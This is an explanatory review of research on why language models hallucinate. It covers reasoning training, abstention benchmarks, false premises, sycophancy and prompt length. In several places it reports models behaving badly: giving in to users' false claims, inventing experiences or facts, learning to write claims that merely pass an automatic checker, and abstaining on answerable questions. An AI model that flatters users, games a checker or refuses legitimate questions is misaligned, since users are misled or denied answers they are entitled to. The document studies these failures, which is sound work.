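The choice of tests may explain the difference in results. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly require a model to recall a fact. Many TruthfulQA and HalluQA questions can lead it to repeat a common misconception, and HaluEval requires it to judge whether an answer is correct. R1 could be better than V3 at recalling an obscure name but worse at rejecting a misconception. In a manual check of 200 errors on HaluEval, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* traced most to incorrect reasoning steps. Such steps would matter less on a test of pure recall.

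### Longer answers

A biography can contain dozens of errors, far more than the one or two possible in a short answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long answers, such as requests for biographies. An automatic checker split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. The table gives the averages.

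| Model | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

Both reasoning models had a lower share of supported claims than their non-reasoning counterparts on all six sets. QwQ-32B gave more correct facts per answer than Qwen2.5-32B, so a user might accept its extra errors in return for more detail. R1 gave fewer correct facts per answer than V3.

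GPT-4o still judged R1's answers better overall than V3's 55% of the time, and QwQ-32B's better than Qwen2.5-32B's 68% of the time. Developers who train a model to win such comparisons could therefore increase hallucination without noticing.

Chen and colleagues suspect that reasoning models hallucinate more because their training rewards success at mathematics and programming but not factual accuracy. To test whether a different reward would help, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write reasoning traces and rewarded it for long answers that were well supported and relevant. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0, so learning to reason doesn't have to make a model less factual.

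The experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with the same reward but no reasoning trace. They also used the same checking method in training and evaluation, though with different models running it, and no human verified the results. The model may therefore have learned partly to write claims that pass the check.

### False statements learned during training

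Reinforcement learning can also teach a model false statements from its own reasoning. Suppose a model answers "Mount Everest" correctly, but its reasoning includes the claim that Everest is in Arizona. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes the whole response more likely, including the false claim.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions. They collected false statements from reasoning traces that led to correct answers, and turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with three other options. They then measured how often the model chose its earlier false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

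After that step, the models chose the falsehood 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for similar, unrewarded falsehoods from questions outside the training set, so it is unlikely that the models had simply become more confident in general.

Reasoning models often correct their own claims, which is useful in mathematics, but these models learned the falsehoods they had retracted about as well as the ones they had not retracted. They also learned more from harder questions, perhaps because the training method gives a larger reward when few attempts succeed. The effect lasted through a second round of training.

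In another version of the test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", which became the correct answer. The models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training that rewarded the falsehood.

Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures don't show how much hallucination in ordinary answers would rise. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models became more likely to generate the falsehoods when given the question. Yet the same kind of training improved overall accuracy on test questions, by an average of 3% on TriviaQA and 9% on questions about a set of articles and stories.

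The experiment also concerns training on factual questions, so it doesn't explain why a model trained only on mathematics would get more facts wrong, unless its traces included false facts too.

### Does better reasoning cost factual reliability?

To establish a trade-off, an experiment would have to show that the same change improves reasoning and makes a model less reliable about facts. Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a formal criterion in their survey. If Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, an experiment meets the criterion when:

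- Δ*R* > δ*R* and Δ*F* < −δ*F*

The two margins, δ*R* and δ*F*, are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, and researchers must choose them in advance. The statistical uncertainty must be small enough to support both the gain and the loss at once. If researchers vary the amount of thinking, they must keep the model and other settings the same. If they vary the training, both versions must start from the same model and differ only in that training.

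Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none that met this criterion, even when they relaxed the requirements about margins and statistical uncertainty. The training methods that Yao and colleagues compared also differ in their data and rewards. Zhao and colleagues varied the level of thinking within a single model, but they measured the length of the thinking and did not separately test reasoning ability. Giving the same models mathematics problems at each level of thinking could fill that gap.

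They would also have to decide how to measure factual reliability. With more thinking, GPT-5 mini became less reliable as measured by error rate, but not necessarily by accuracy. There could still be a trade-off if the criterion isn't met, as Yu and colleagues point out, since that means only that nobody has yet tested for one properly.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues, who created PRISM, comes fairly close. It isn't among the eight comparisons that Yu and colleagues discuss individually. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then tested it on PRISM. The table shows the percentage of marks lost, which PRISM calls the hallucination rate.

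| PRISM test | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.99% | 89.09% | −5.90 |
| Knowledge error | 43.15% | 67.02% | +23.87 |
| Missing knowledge | 11.95% | 29.56% | +17.61 |
| Instruction-following error | 35.28% | 61.87% | +26.59 |

After training, the model did better at mathematics and worse on factual knowledge, which fits a trade-off. These changes are too large to be due to chance in which questions it got right. It answered 28 of 559 mathematics questions correctly before training and 61 after, and its results on knowledge errors worsened by much more.

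But the training may have damaged the model. Its ability to follow instructions fell even more than its knowledge scores, and a model that doesn't follow the required format can lose marks on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Many of the missing-knowledge tasks, for example, require the exact reply "No_Info". The results also don't show how many of the new failures were confident false statements.

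Wu and colleagues didn't include a comparison model with the same amount of training on something other than reasoning. They tested Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama, which lost fewer marks than the original on both knowledge tests, so further training doesn't always cause this kind of damage. But Meta's training was far larger and more varied, which makes that version a poor control. Wu and colleagues also don't state outright in the main text that the mathematics training started from the same version of Llama as the baseline.

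The gain in reasoning is narrow too. The table covers only mathematics, where the model still failed 89% of the questions, and the results come from one small model and one set of training data. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with full reasoning traces and one with only the final answers, and repeat the training several times. It would then test both copies on reasoning and on facts, counting wrong answers separately from abstentions and badly formatted replies.

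## Tests with opinion questions, false premises and questions without an answer

A model that suggests painting a kitchen green hasn't hallucinated, but people and models usually support opinions with factual claims, which can be false.

### How an answer about an opinion can be hallucinated

A reply to an opinion question can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Fault | Question | Reply | What is wrong |
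|---|---|---|---|
| Invented supporting fact | Can you recommend films based on my personal data? | You like drama and emotional depth, so try *A Beautiful Mind* | The model has no data about the user |
| Invented personal experience | What is your gender? | Male | The model has no gender |
| Contested view presented as settled | What is the color of happiness? | Everyone agrees that it is yellow | There is no such agreement |
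| Accepted false premise | Why are all Saudis rich? | Because of the country's oil | Not all Saudis are rich |

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the film recommendation, which came from a small model, OLMo 7B. Alansari and Luqman give the reply about gender as an example. The questions about happiness and Saudis come from their HalluScore test, but the replies to them are invented here for illustration.

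Replies that state a contested view are the hardest of these to judge. The model's reply is false because it claims that everyone agrees. If the model had replied only "yellow", the reply would contain no false statement of fact. Tests often count any single, unqualified answer to a subjective question as a failure, so their failure rates probably include some replies that contain nothing false.

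False premises are just as common in factual questions. Kirichenko and colleagues asked OLMo when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which is by Mark Twain. In OLMo's answer, Orwell finished the book in 1939 and it was published in 1938.

Whether an answer is wrong sometimes depends on what the user meant. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a TruthfulQA question about who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is. GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered "Quasimodo", a character in a novel by Victor Hugo, while the reference answer is "I have no comment". A user who was thinking of the novel would consider "Quasimodo" correct. The models should have mentioned that he is fictional, but omitting this is a much smaller fault than inventing a book by Orwell.

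### Six kinds of question in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Kirichenko and colleagues took 17 of these from earlier work and made the other three by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. They sorted the questions on which a model should abstain into six kinds. The table gives an example of each kind and the share that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered anyway.

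| Kind | Example | Answered instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 47% |
| Missing context | A counselor was advising Betty and James. Who wants to major in science? | 31% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | 27% |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 21% |
| Unclear intent | When is the last time we missed the NCAA tournament? | 18% |
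| Out of date | What is the current audience score of the latest season of a television series? | 5% |

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include answers of "I don't know", requests for clarification, corrections of false premises and, for subjective questions, descriptions of several points of view.

False premises gave Llama the most trouble, but the ranking is only a rough guide. The kinds of question come from different data sets, and nobody matched them for difficulty. On a smaller sample with 100 questions from each data set, the figure for subjective questions was 35% instead of 27%, and for out-of-date questions 26% instead of 5%. The automatic judge that decided which replies were abstentions was Llama 3.1 8B itself, so in this table the model was marking its own replies. The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and missed about one abstention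 in six.

The subjective group combines four data sets: requests for opinions, requests that treat the model as a person, controversial questions and moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the model has to choose between listed actions, and it fails if it simply picks one when the right choice is unclear. Picking one may be overconfident, but it isn't a false statement. The judge also ignored accuracy, so a balanced answer full of invented facts would have passed. The 27% therefore measures how readily Llama takes a position, and its hallucination rate could be higher or lower.

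The false-premise group also has four data sets. A failure on these is much more likely to be a hallucination, because answering the question as written usually means affirming something untrue.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Averaged over all the data sets, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters abstained 66% of the time when it should have, compared with 64% for the 70-billion version and 68% for the 405-billion version. The best average was 71%, for Qwen2.5 32B, which still had trouble with subjective questions, false premises and missing context. Results varied widely between data sets. Models were almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions, but they almost never abstained on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

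### Abstention after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Both had learned to reason from example traces.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
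| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Accuracy rose by 3 and 5 percentage points, while abstention fell by 20 and 28. The average fall in abstention, 24 points, is the paper's best-known result. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training usually covers.

Kirichenko and colleagues took one problem about a ladder sliding down a wall and deleted everything except the final question, which asks how fast the top is moving when it is 3 metres above the ground. In its reasoning trace, s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried a length of 5 metres, then 6, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 metres per second without any caveat.

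The test setup may have made this worse. The researchers stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted "Final Answer:" before s1.1's reply, which could easily discourage a model from saying there is no answer. None of the four answer options for the ladder problem allowed for missing information either.

Not all reasoning training had such a large effect. The Tülu 3 developers released a copy of each model after every stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered average abstention only from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise sets.

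When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more of the answerable problems but got no better at abstaining on unanswerable ones, and on one set it got worse. o1's abstention rate showed no clear trend as its reasoning effort increased. On science questions with missing context, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

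### Mathematics problems with no answer

The ladder problem belongs to a wider group of mathematics problems that a model can solve only by making something up. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected many of them for *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. Their data set, UMWP, has 2,600 ordinary school problems and 2,600 that human annotators had altered so that they had no definite answer. The altered problems fall into five types:

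- **Ambiguous information (49%)**: Jack received "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening. How many more came in the afternoon and evening than in the morning?
- **Missing information (32%)**: Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. How many do they have in total?
- **Unrealistic conditions (11%)**: How many triangles with a height and width of zero fit inside a square?
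- **Missing question (5%)**: A problem about a baker's cakes ends with "How many?"
- **Unrelated object (4%)**: Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells them for 60 cents each. What is his profit on each apple?

Sun and colleagues used an F1 score, which is high only if a model identifies most of the unanswerable problems and rarely rejects answerable ones. Of the models they compared with people, GPT-4 scored highest, at 85%, while five volunteers averaged 93% on a sample of 200 problems. A model could also pass by answering with a formula, such as 13 − *x* for the problem about Jack's emails.

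Some of the problems are less clear-cut. In one, Joshua makes 10 cents on each orange, but the question asks about an "apple". A model that answers "10 cents" has probably assumed that "apple" is a mistake. A careful tutor would point out the mismatch, but might well give the same figure.

Reinforcement learning can almost eliminate abstention on such problems if the training includes only solvable ones. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained this way mostly declined under 10% of unanswerable questions, and often about 1%. Making one in ten training problems unanswerable largely fixed this, usually with only a modest loss of accuracy on solvable problems. On UMWP, the share of unanswerable problems that Qwen2.5-7B declined rose from 1% to 81%. Training had a much smaller effect on the Tülu models, so the choice of training problems may matter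 more than reinforcement learning itself.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The ladder problem suggests that a model can detect missing information and still make up an answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens by checking reasoning traces and final answers separately. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters detected that information was missing in 45% of unanswerable problems but abstained on only 19%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters detected it in 53% and abstained on 21%. Both models therefore abstained on only about 40% of the problems where they had detected missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often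 fail to state this.

Gu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on a mix of solvable and unanswerable problems. Abstention rose to 53% for the DeepSeek model and 64% for Qwen. It rose further, to 89% and 72%, when they also trained the models to first decide whether a problem had an answer, and to stop if it didn't. But the DeepSeek model then failed to answer about 8% of the solvable problems and Qwen about 5%, though both had answered all of them before.

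Two of the same researchers, Li and Gu (2026), later found in *AbstentionOPSD* that a single training problem could be enough to teach a model to abstain from unanswerable questions. The problem involves a 36-minute call from a payphone that charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but it doesn't give the rate for the first 16. They trained Qwen3 models on it for ten steps, adjusting each model to respond as it would if the prompt had told it to abstain from such questions. The table shows the results on 744 test questions.

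| Model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Solvable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, with an instruction to abstain | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on one problem | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, with an instruction to abstain | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on one problem | 86% | 89% |

The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. Ten training steps on a payphone problem can't have taught the models much about either subject, so they must already have been able to recognize many of these gaps. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained the 4B model on the complete problem, it handled only 46% of the unanswerable questions correctly. But training on one ordinary arithmetic problem raised the figure to 61%, so a little of the benefit may not depend on the training problem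 lacking information.

Much of the gain came from the instruction alone, so models can abstain correctly far more often than they do by default. The instruction was only two sentences long, and a user could add something similar to any prompt.

Some of the newest models abstain readily, at least when a test offers that option. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks questions about satellite images and accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Ten models gave this answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct, though Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5. Several models also abstained too often. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs on one group of questions that did have answers. It declined 25 questions in this group on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

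Models may abstain less in ordinary use than these tests of bare questions suggest, at least when users explain what they are trying to do. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gives models retrieved documents and questions that begin with a scenario describing a player's situation. On average, ten models correctly abstained 51% of the time with the scenario and 57% without it, and every model did better without it.

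### How little the tests cover opinions

Most of this evidence concerns false premises and missing information, and much less of it concerns opinions. Alansari and Luqman removed opinion questions that had no single verifiable answer when they built HalluScore, and all 20 of the subjective questions left in the test have deliberately misleading wording. They are closer to trick questions than to the questions people usually want advice on, such as whether to rent or buy a home.

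Llama 4 Maverick and the two Grok models reportedly did relatively badly on the subjective questions, but there were so few questions that this could easily be due to chance.

HalluScore and AbstentionBench also have different criteria for a good answer. Suppose a model says that many people believe happiness is yellow, while others think of it as blue. HalluScore's rules count answers with "many people believe" as hallucinations, but the same reply should pass under AbstentionBench's rules because it gives more than one point of view.

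Researchers disagree about whether answering a hypothetical question counts as hallucination. Alansari and Luqman ask whether doctors would recommend sunglasses if the sun rose at sunset, and they treat a direct answer as a hallucination because the situation is impossible. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of counterfactual questions because speculation may be a reasonable answer. Leaving out questions that begin with "if" seems better, since a model can discuss an imaginary situation without claiming that it is real.

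Neither HalluScore nor AbstentionBench separately tests claims of personal experience in much detail. Alansari and Luqman suggest the term "anthropomorphism hallucination" for cases where a model invents a human trait such as an age, an emotion or a belief. HalluScore has 30 questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you human?", and the DeepSeek models did relatively badly on them. AbstentionBench includes requests that treat the model as a person, but its results for subjective questions combine these requests with questions about controversies and moral dilemmas.

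Questions about identity are also an indirect test of whether a model invents experiences. A model could correctly say that it isn't human and then, in another conversation, recommend a restaurant by describing a meal it claims to have eaten there. That would be more harmful than stating the wrong gender, since the user might take it for a customer's review. A better test would be to ask for ordinary recommendations and count how many replies include invented experiences.

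These tests can't establish whether opinion questions cause more hallucinations than factual ones. To find out, researchers would need to ask models a large set of ordinary opinion questions and check every factual claim in the replies.

### Giving in to the user

A model may give a correct answer and then abandon it because the user disagrees. For example, it may give the right year for the signing of a treaty, then accept a wrong one after the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. It differs from a gap in the model's knowledge, which is likely to produce a wrong answer whatever the user believes.

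To separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by user pressure, researchers can ask each question neutrally before applying pressure. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, but only 50 after the user insists on a wrong answer to each one. The error rate has risen from 20% to 50%, though the model's stored knowledge hasn't changed. Better knowledge would help with the 20 original errors, but not with the 30 that the pressure caused.

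A good test must also include users who are right, because otherwise a model could do well by never changing its answer, even when the user validly corrects it. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested both misleading and corrective persuasion. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o got only 27% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

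In *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026), University of Arizona News describes an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* with seven older models. The researchers repeated false statements during long conversations and also tried increasingly argumentative prompts. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to confirm the repeated falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement.

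All seven models gave in more easily on obscure topics. Rare facts therefore seem to cause errors both because a model is less likely to get them right at first and because it is less likely to keep a correct answer when a user disagrees. Deferring can be reasonable, since a user who asks about an obscure subject may have better information than the model.

When the researchers gave the models a second chance, four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time. This suggests that those models still had the right information. The evidence is weaker if the second request hinted that the first answer was wrong, because a model that gives in easily would also change its answer. DeepSeek-R1 also ranked as the model most easily persuaded by argument, but mostly because it often replied sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its answers.

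In Stuff (2026), a technology magazine, a researcher reports a similar ranking for five chatbots given false claims about films and novels. Claude resisted the claims best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researcher says it isn't clear why some resist better than others.

A model that agrees with a user that a film is dull has said nothing false, unlike a model that accepts a false date. The user learns little from the agreement, though, if the model would also have agreed that the film was thrilling. The reply becomes a hallucination if the model invents bad reviews to support the user's view, or says that it was bored too. Researchers could test for this by having one user praise a film and another criticize it, then checking the factual claims the model makes to each.

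## The length of the question, the context and the answer

A claim that "length" causes hallucination could be about the question, the context (the text supplied with the question), the reasoning trace or the answer, and the evidence is different for each. For example, a user pastes in a 20-page contract and asks, "Can my landlord keep the deposit?" A reasoning model writes a 2,000-word trace and then answers "No". The question has six words, the context has 20 pages, and the answer has one word.

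Errors are often more common when the question or the reasoning trace is long, partly because hard problems take more words to state and solve. Irrelevant context can lower accuracy even when the problem stays the same. Long answers contain more false claims mainly because they contain more claims.

### Long questions

Alansari and Luqman give the average length of each type of question in HalluScore. Calculation questions average 20.97 words, confusion questions 15.26, knowledge questions 9.29, false-premise questions 8.68 and misconception questions 7.71. They attribute the greater length of the calculation and confusion questions to the reasoning they require. They report no effect of length within a type.

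Length is a poor guide even across types. False-premise questions are slightly shorter than knowledge questions, yet knowledge questions had the lowest hallucination rates.

Mixing question types can also make length look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose a test has 100 recall questions averaging 9 words and 100 calculations averaging 21 words. The table shows invented results for the shorter and longer halves of each type.

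| Type | Wrong in the shorter half | Wrong in the longer half | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (average 9 words) | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Calculation (average 21 words) | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40% |

Within each question type, longer questions have no higher error rate than shorter ones. When the types are pooled, long questions have twice the error rate of short ones, but only because more of them belong to the types with high error rates.

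A fair test would make a question longer without changing what it asks. Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to this when they added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems, but such clauses can also mislead a model.

### Irrelevant text in the prompt

This kind of test is easier to run on the context, because researchers can add any amount of irrelevant text. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested five models on true-or-false questions that each depended on two facts in the prompt. For example, a model had to judge whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton, given that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker and Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton. As the researchers added irrelevant text, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% at only 3,000 tokens, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

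Padding a prompt with other text makes the relevant facts harder to find, so Levy and colleagues also tried lengthening prompts by repeating the relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models also more often gave no answer when prompts were longer. These cases counted as errors, so the fall in accuracy probably overstates the rise in hallucination.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the details of a problem and the question about it. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem exactly, to check whether they could still find the facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2% with the essays added.

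The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one prompt, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. The task is to find x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and that the problem had no definite answer.

The effect on larger models was mixed. The table shows accuracy without padding and with 30,000 tokens of spaces.

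| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% → 80.8% | 82.4% → 81.4% | 68.3% → 65.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.3% → 89.3% | 82.2% → 14.6% | 90.2% → 85.4% |
| Gemini | 83.2% → 89.4% | 81.9% → 78.0% | 86.0% → 84.2% |

Most of the changes are small, and Gemini did better at mathematics with the spaces than without them. Claude's MMLU score fell sharply to 14.6%, below the roughly 25% that guessing among four options would give. This suggests that many replies contained no usable answer, so the drop is probably not a failure of reasoning.

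Blank space may also be a poor substitute for neutral filler text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU. The model got 59.1% right without filler. When filler brought the prompts to about 4,000 tokens, it got 57.5% right with neutral text but only 36.0% with spaces. Thousands of consecutive spaces are rare in ordinary text, which may be why they lowered accuracy so much more.

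Du and colleagues also argued that length itself lowers accuracy, because accuracy still fell when they hid the padding from the model but kept the question at its original distance from the facts. Liu repeated this with a simpler task, in which the prompt contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" and the model has to give the code at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible filler, but only about half the time when the same filler was hidden. Hiding text leaves a gap in the position numbering that doesn't occur in training, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of length.

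When the filler was instead similar sentences giving codes for randomly chosen nouns, the model was right only 11–21% of the time in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu concludes that competing statements cause most failures to find a fact. But some of these sentences gave a different code for the river, and nothing in the prompt marked 4821 as the right one, so any reader would have had to guess. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradictory code, all five models tested were right at least 97% of the time, so sentences that merely looked similar did little harm.

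The experiments' results are compatible if finding a fact and reasoning with it are different tasks. Even a small model can find one sentence in a long prompt of neutral text, but a long prompt may make it worse at using what it finds. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant passages and then answer from the copy, which improved its score on a test of long prompts by up to 4%. None of the three studies tested the leading models of 2026, so prompt length could affect those models much less.

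### Long traces and wrong answers

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning traces. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, on four sets of questions, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The lengths overlapped a lot, so a long trace is weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, collected ten answers to each question from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer, including the reasoning.

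| Model | Problems | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

The researchers capped each response at about 8,000 tokens. The cap probably explains part of the gap on MATH, because a model that reached it may have been cut off before giving an answer.

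Difficulty could explain much of the rest, since harder problems take more steps and offer more chances to go wrong. In support of this, Su and colleagues found that DeepScaleR wrote longer responses to harder problems even among those it always got right. On MATH, its responses to these averaged 1,691 tokens for problems the other model also always solved, and 2,833 for problems the other model sometimes or always got wrong.

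Other models also adjust the length of their reasoning. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on matching street-level images to maps. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer reasoning traces for the problems that people took longer to solve. But two versions of a smaller model, both trained further on the task, wrote traces of almost constant length, so trace length doesn't indicate difficulty in every model.

If difficulty causes both long outputs and errors, longer outputs should also be wrong more often in models without reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found this pattern in tests of eight models on competition mathematics. Length alone would distinguish a random right answer from a random wrong one about 87% of the time for reasoning models and 88% for the others. Length was a weaker signal for all eight models on other kinds of problem, so a length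 cutoff that works for mathematics may not work elsewhere.

Longer answers are more often wrong even when the question is the same, so difficulty can't fully explain the link between length and error. Su and colleagues ranked ten answers to each question by length. Accuracy peaked between the shortest and the fourth shortest, depending on the model and the problems, and then declined. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise found that shorter answers were more accurate on the hardest MATH problems.

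Longer reasoning may cause more mistakes, but a model that has made a mistake may also reason for longer as it tries other approaches. Experiments that set the thinking budget avoid this problem because the researchers choose how much the model thinks before it makes any mistake.

### Hallucinations in software diagrams

The length of the model's reasoning trace had no clear relationship with hallucination in a study of software design. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tested how DeepSeek-R1 turns written requirements into UML class diagrams, which show the parts of a planned program and how they relate. The model attempted each of 20 exercises three times, at three different levels of randomness. In an exercise about a film shop, it added suppliers and restocking orders that were not in the requirements.

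Human annotators counted the hallucinations in each of the 60 attempts, including contradictions between the reasoning and the diagram. The count had almost no correlation with the length of the trace (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = −0.011, p = 0.934). The quarter of attempts with the shortest traces averaged 6.20 hallucinations and the quarter with the longest averaged 5.93. The two middle quarters averaged 7.27 and 8.67, but this rise and fall could be due to chance.

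This result doesn't contradict the findings from mathematics. The mathematics studies compare right and wrong final answers to problems that differ greatly in difficulty, while Rahmanian and colleagues counted faults in attempts at broadly similar exercises. Sixty attempts are also too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction.

More complex requirements went with fewer hallucinations (ρ = −0.325, p = 0.011), especially fewer departures from the requirements. But the researchers calculated complexity almost entirely from the amount of text:

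- Complexity = (0.4 × sentences + 0.2 × words + 0.2 × different words + 0.2 × words left after removing common ones such as "the") / 10

Longer requirements were associated with fewer hallucinations. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that longer requirements may contain more explicit information, which would leave less for the model to invent. This is compatible with the padding experiments, because the extra text in those experiments added nothing useful.

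The evidence for this benefit is weak. The p-value treats the 60 attempts as independent, but they come from only 20 sets of requirements. Among 20 independent cases, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Long answers

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia and Google results. Factual precision, the share of claims the checker judged to be supported, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

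A long biography also makes many more claims, so it contains more errors than the fall of four percentage points alone would produce. The table assumes 12 claims per 100 words and independent errors.

| | 100 words | 500 words, if precision stayed the same | 500 words, with the measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Precision | 94.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Expected false claims | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
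| Chance of at least one false claim | 49% | 97% | Over 99% |

More than half of the increase in false claims would occur even if precision stayed the same. The longer biography would also contain almost five times as many true claims, so a user who needs detail might prefer it. In practice, errors probably cluster in the biographies of obscure people, so more of the other biographies would be free of errors.

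Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall in precision:

- **Early errors lead to later ones.** They put errors in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography had a precision of 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.
- **The text already written gets in the way.** They had GPT-4o write 200 words about a person's career after a section on the person's early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the second only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
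- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Precision was 86.0% when GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life and 400 on career in separate answers. It was 88.3% when each answer covered both topics in 200 words apiece. The total length and the topics were the same, but the model needed fewer facts on each topic at a time.

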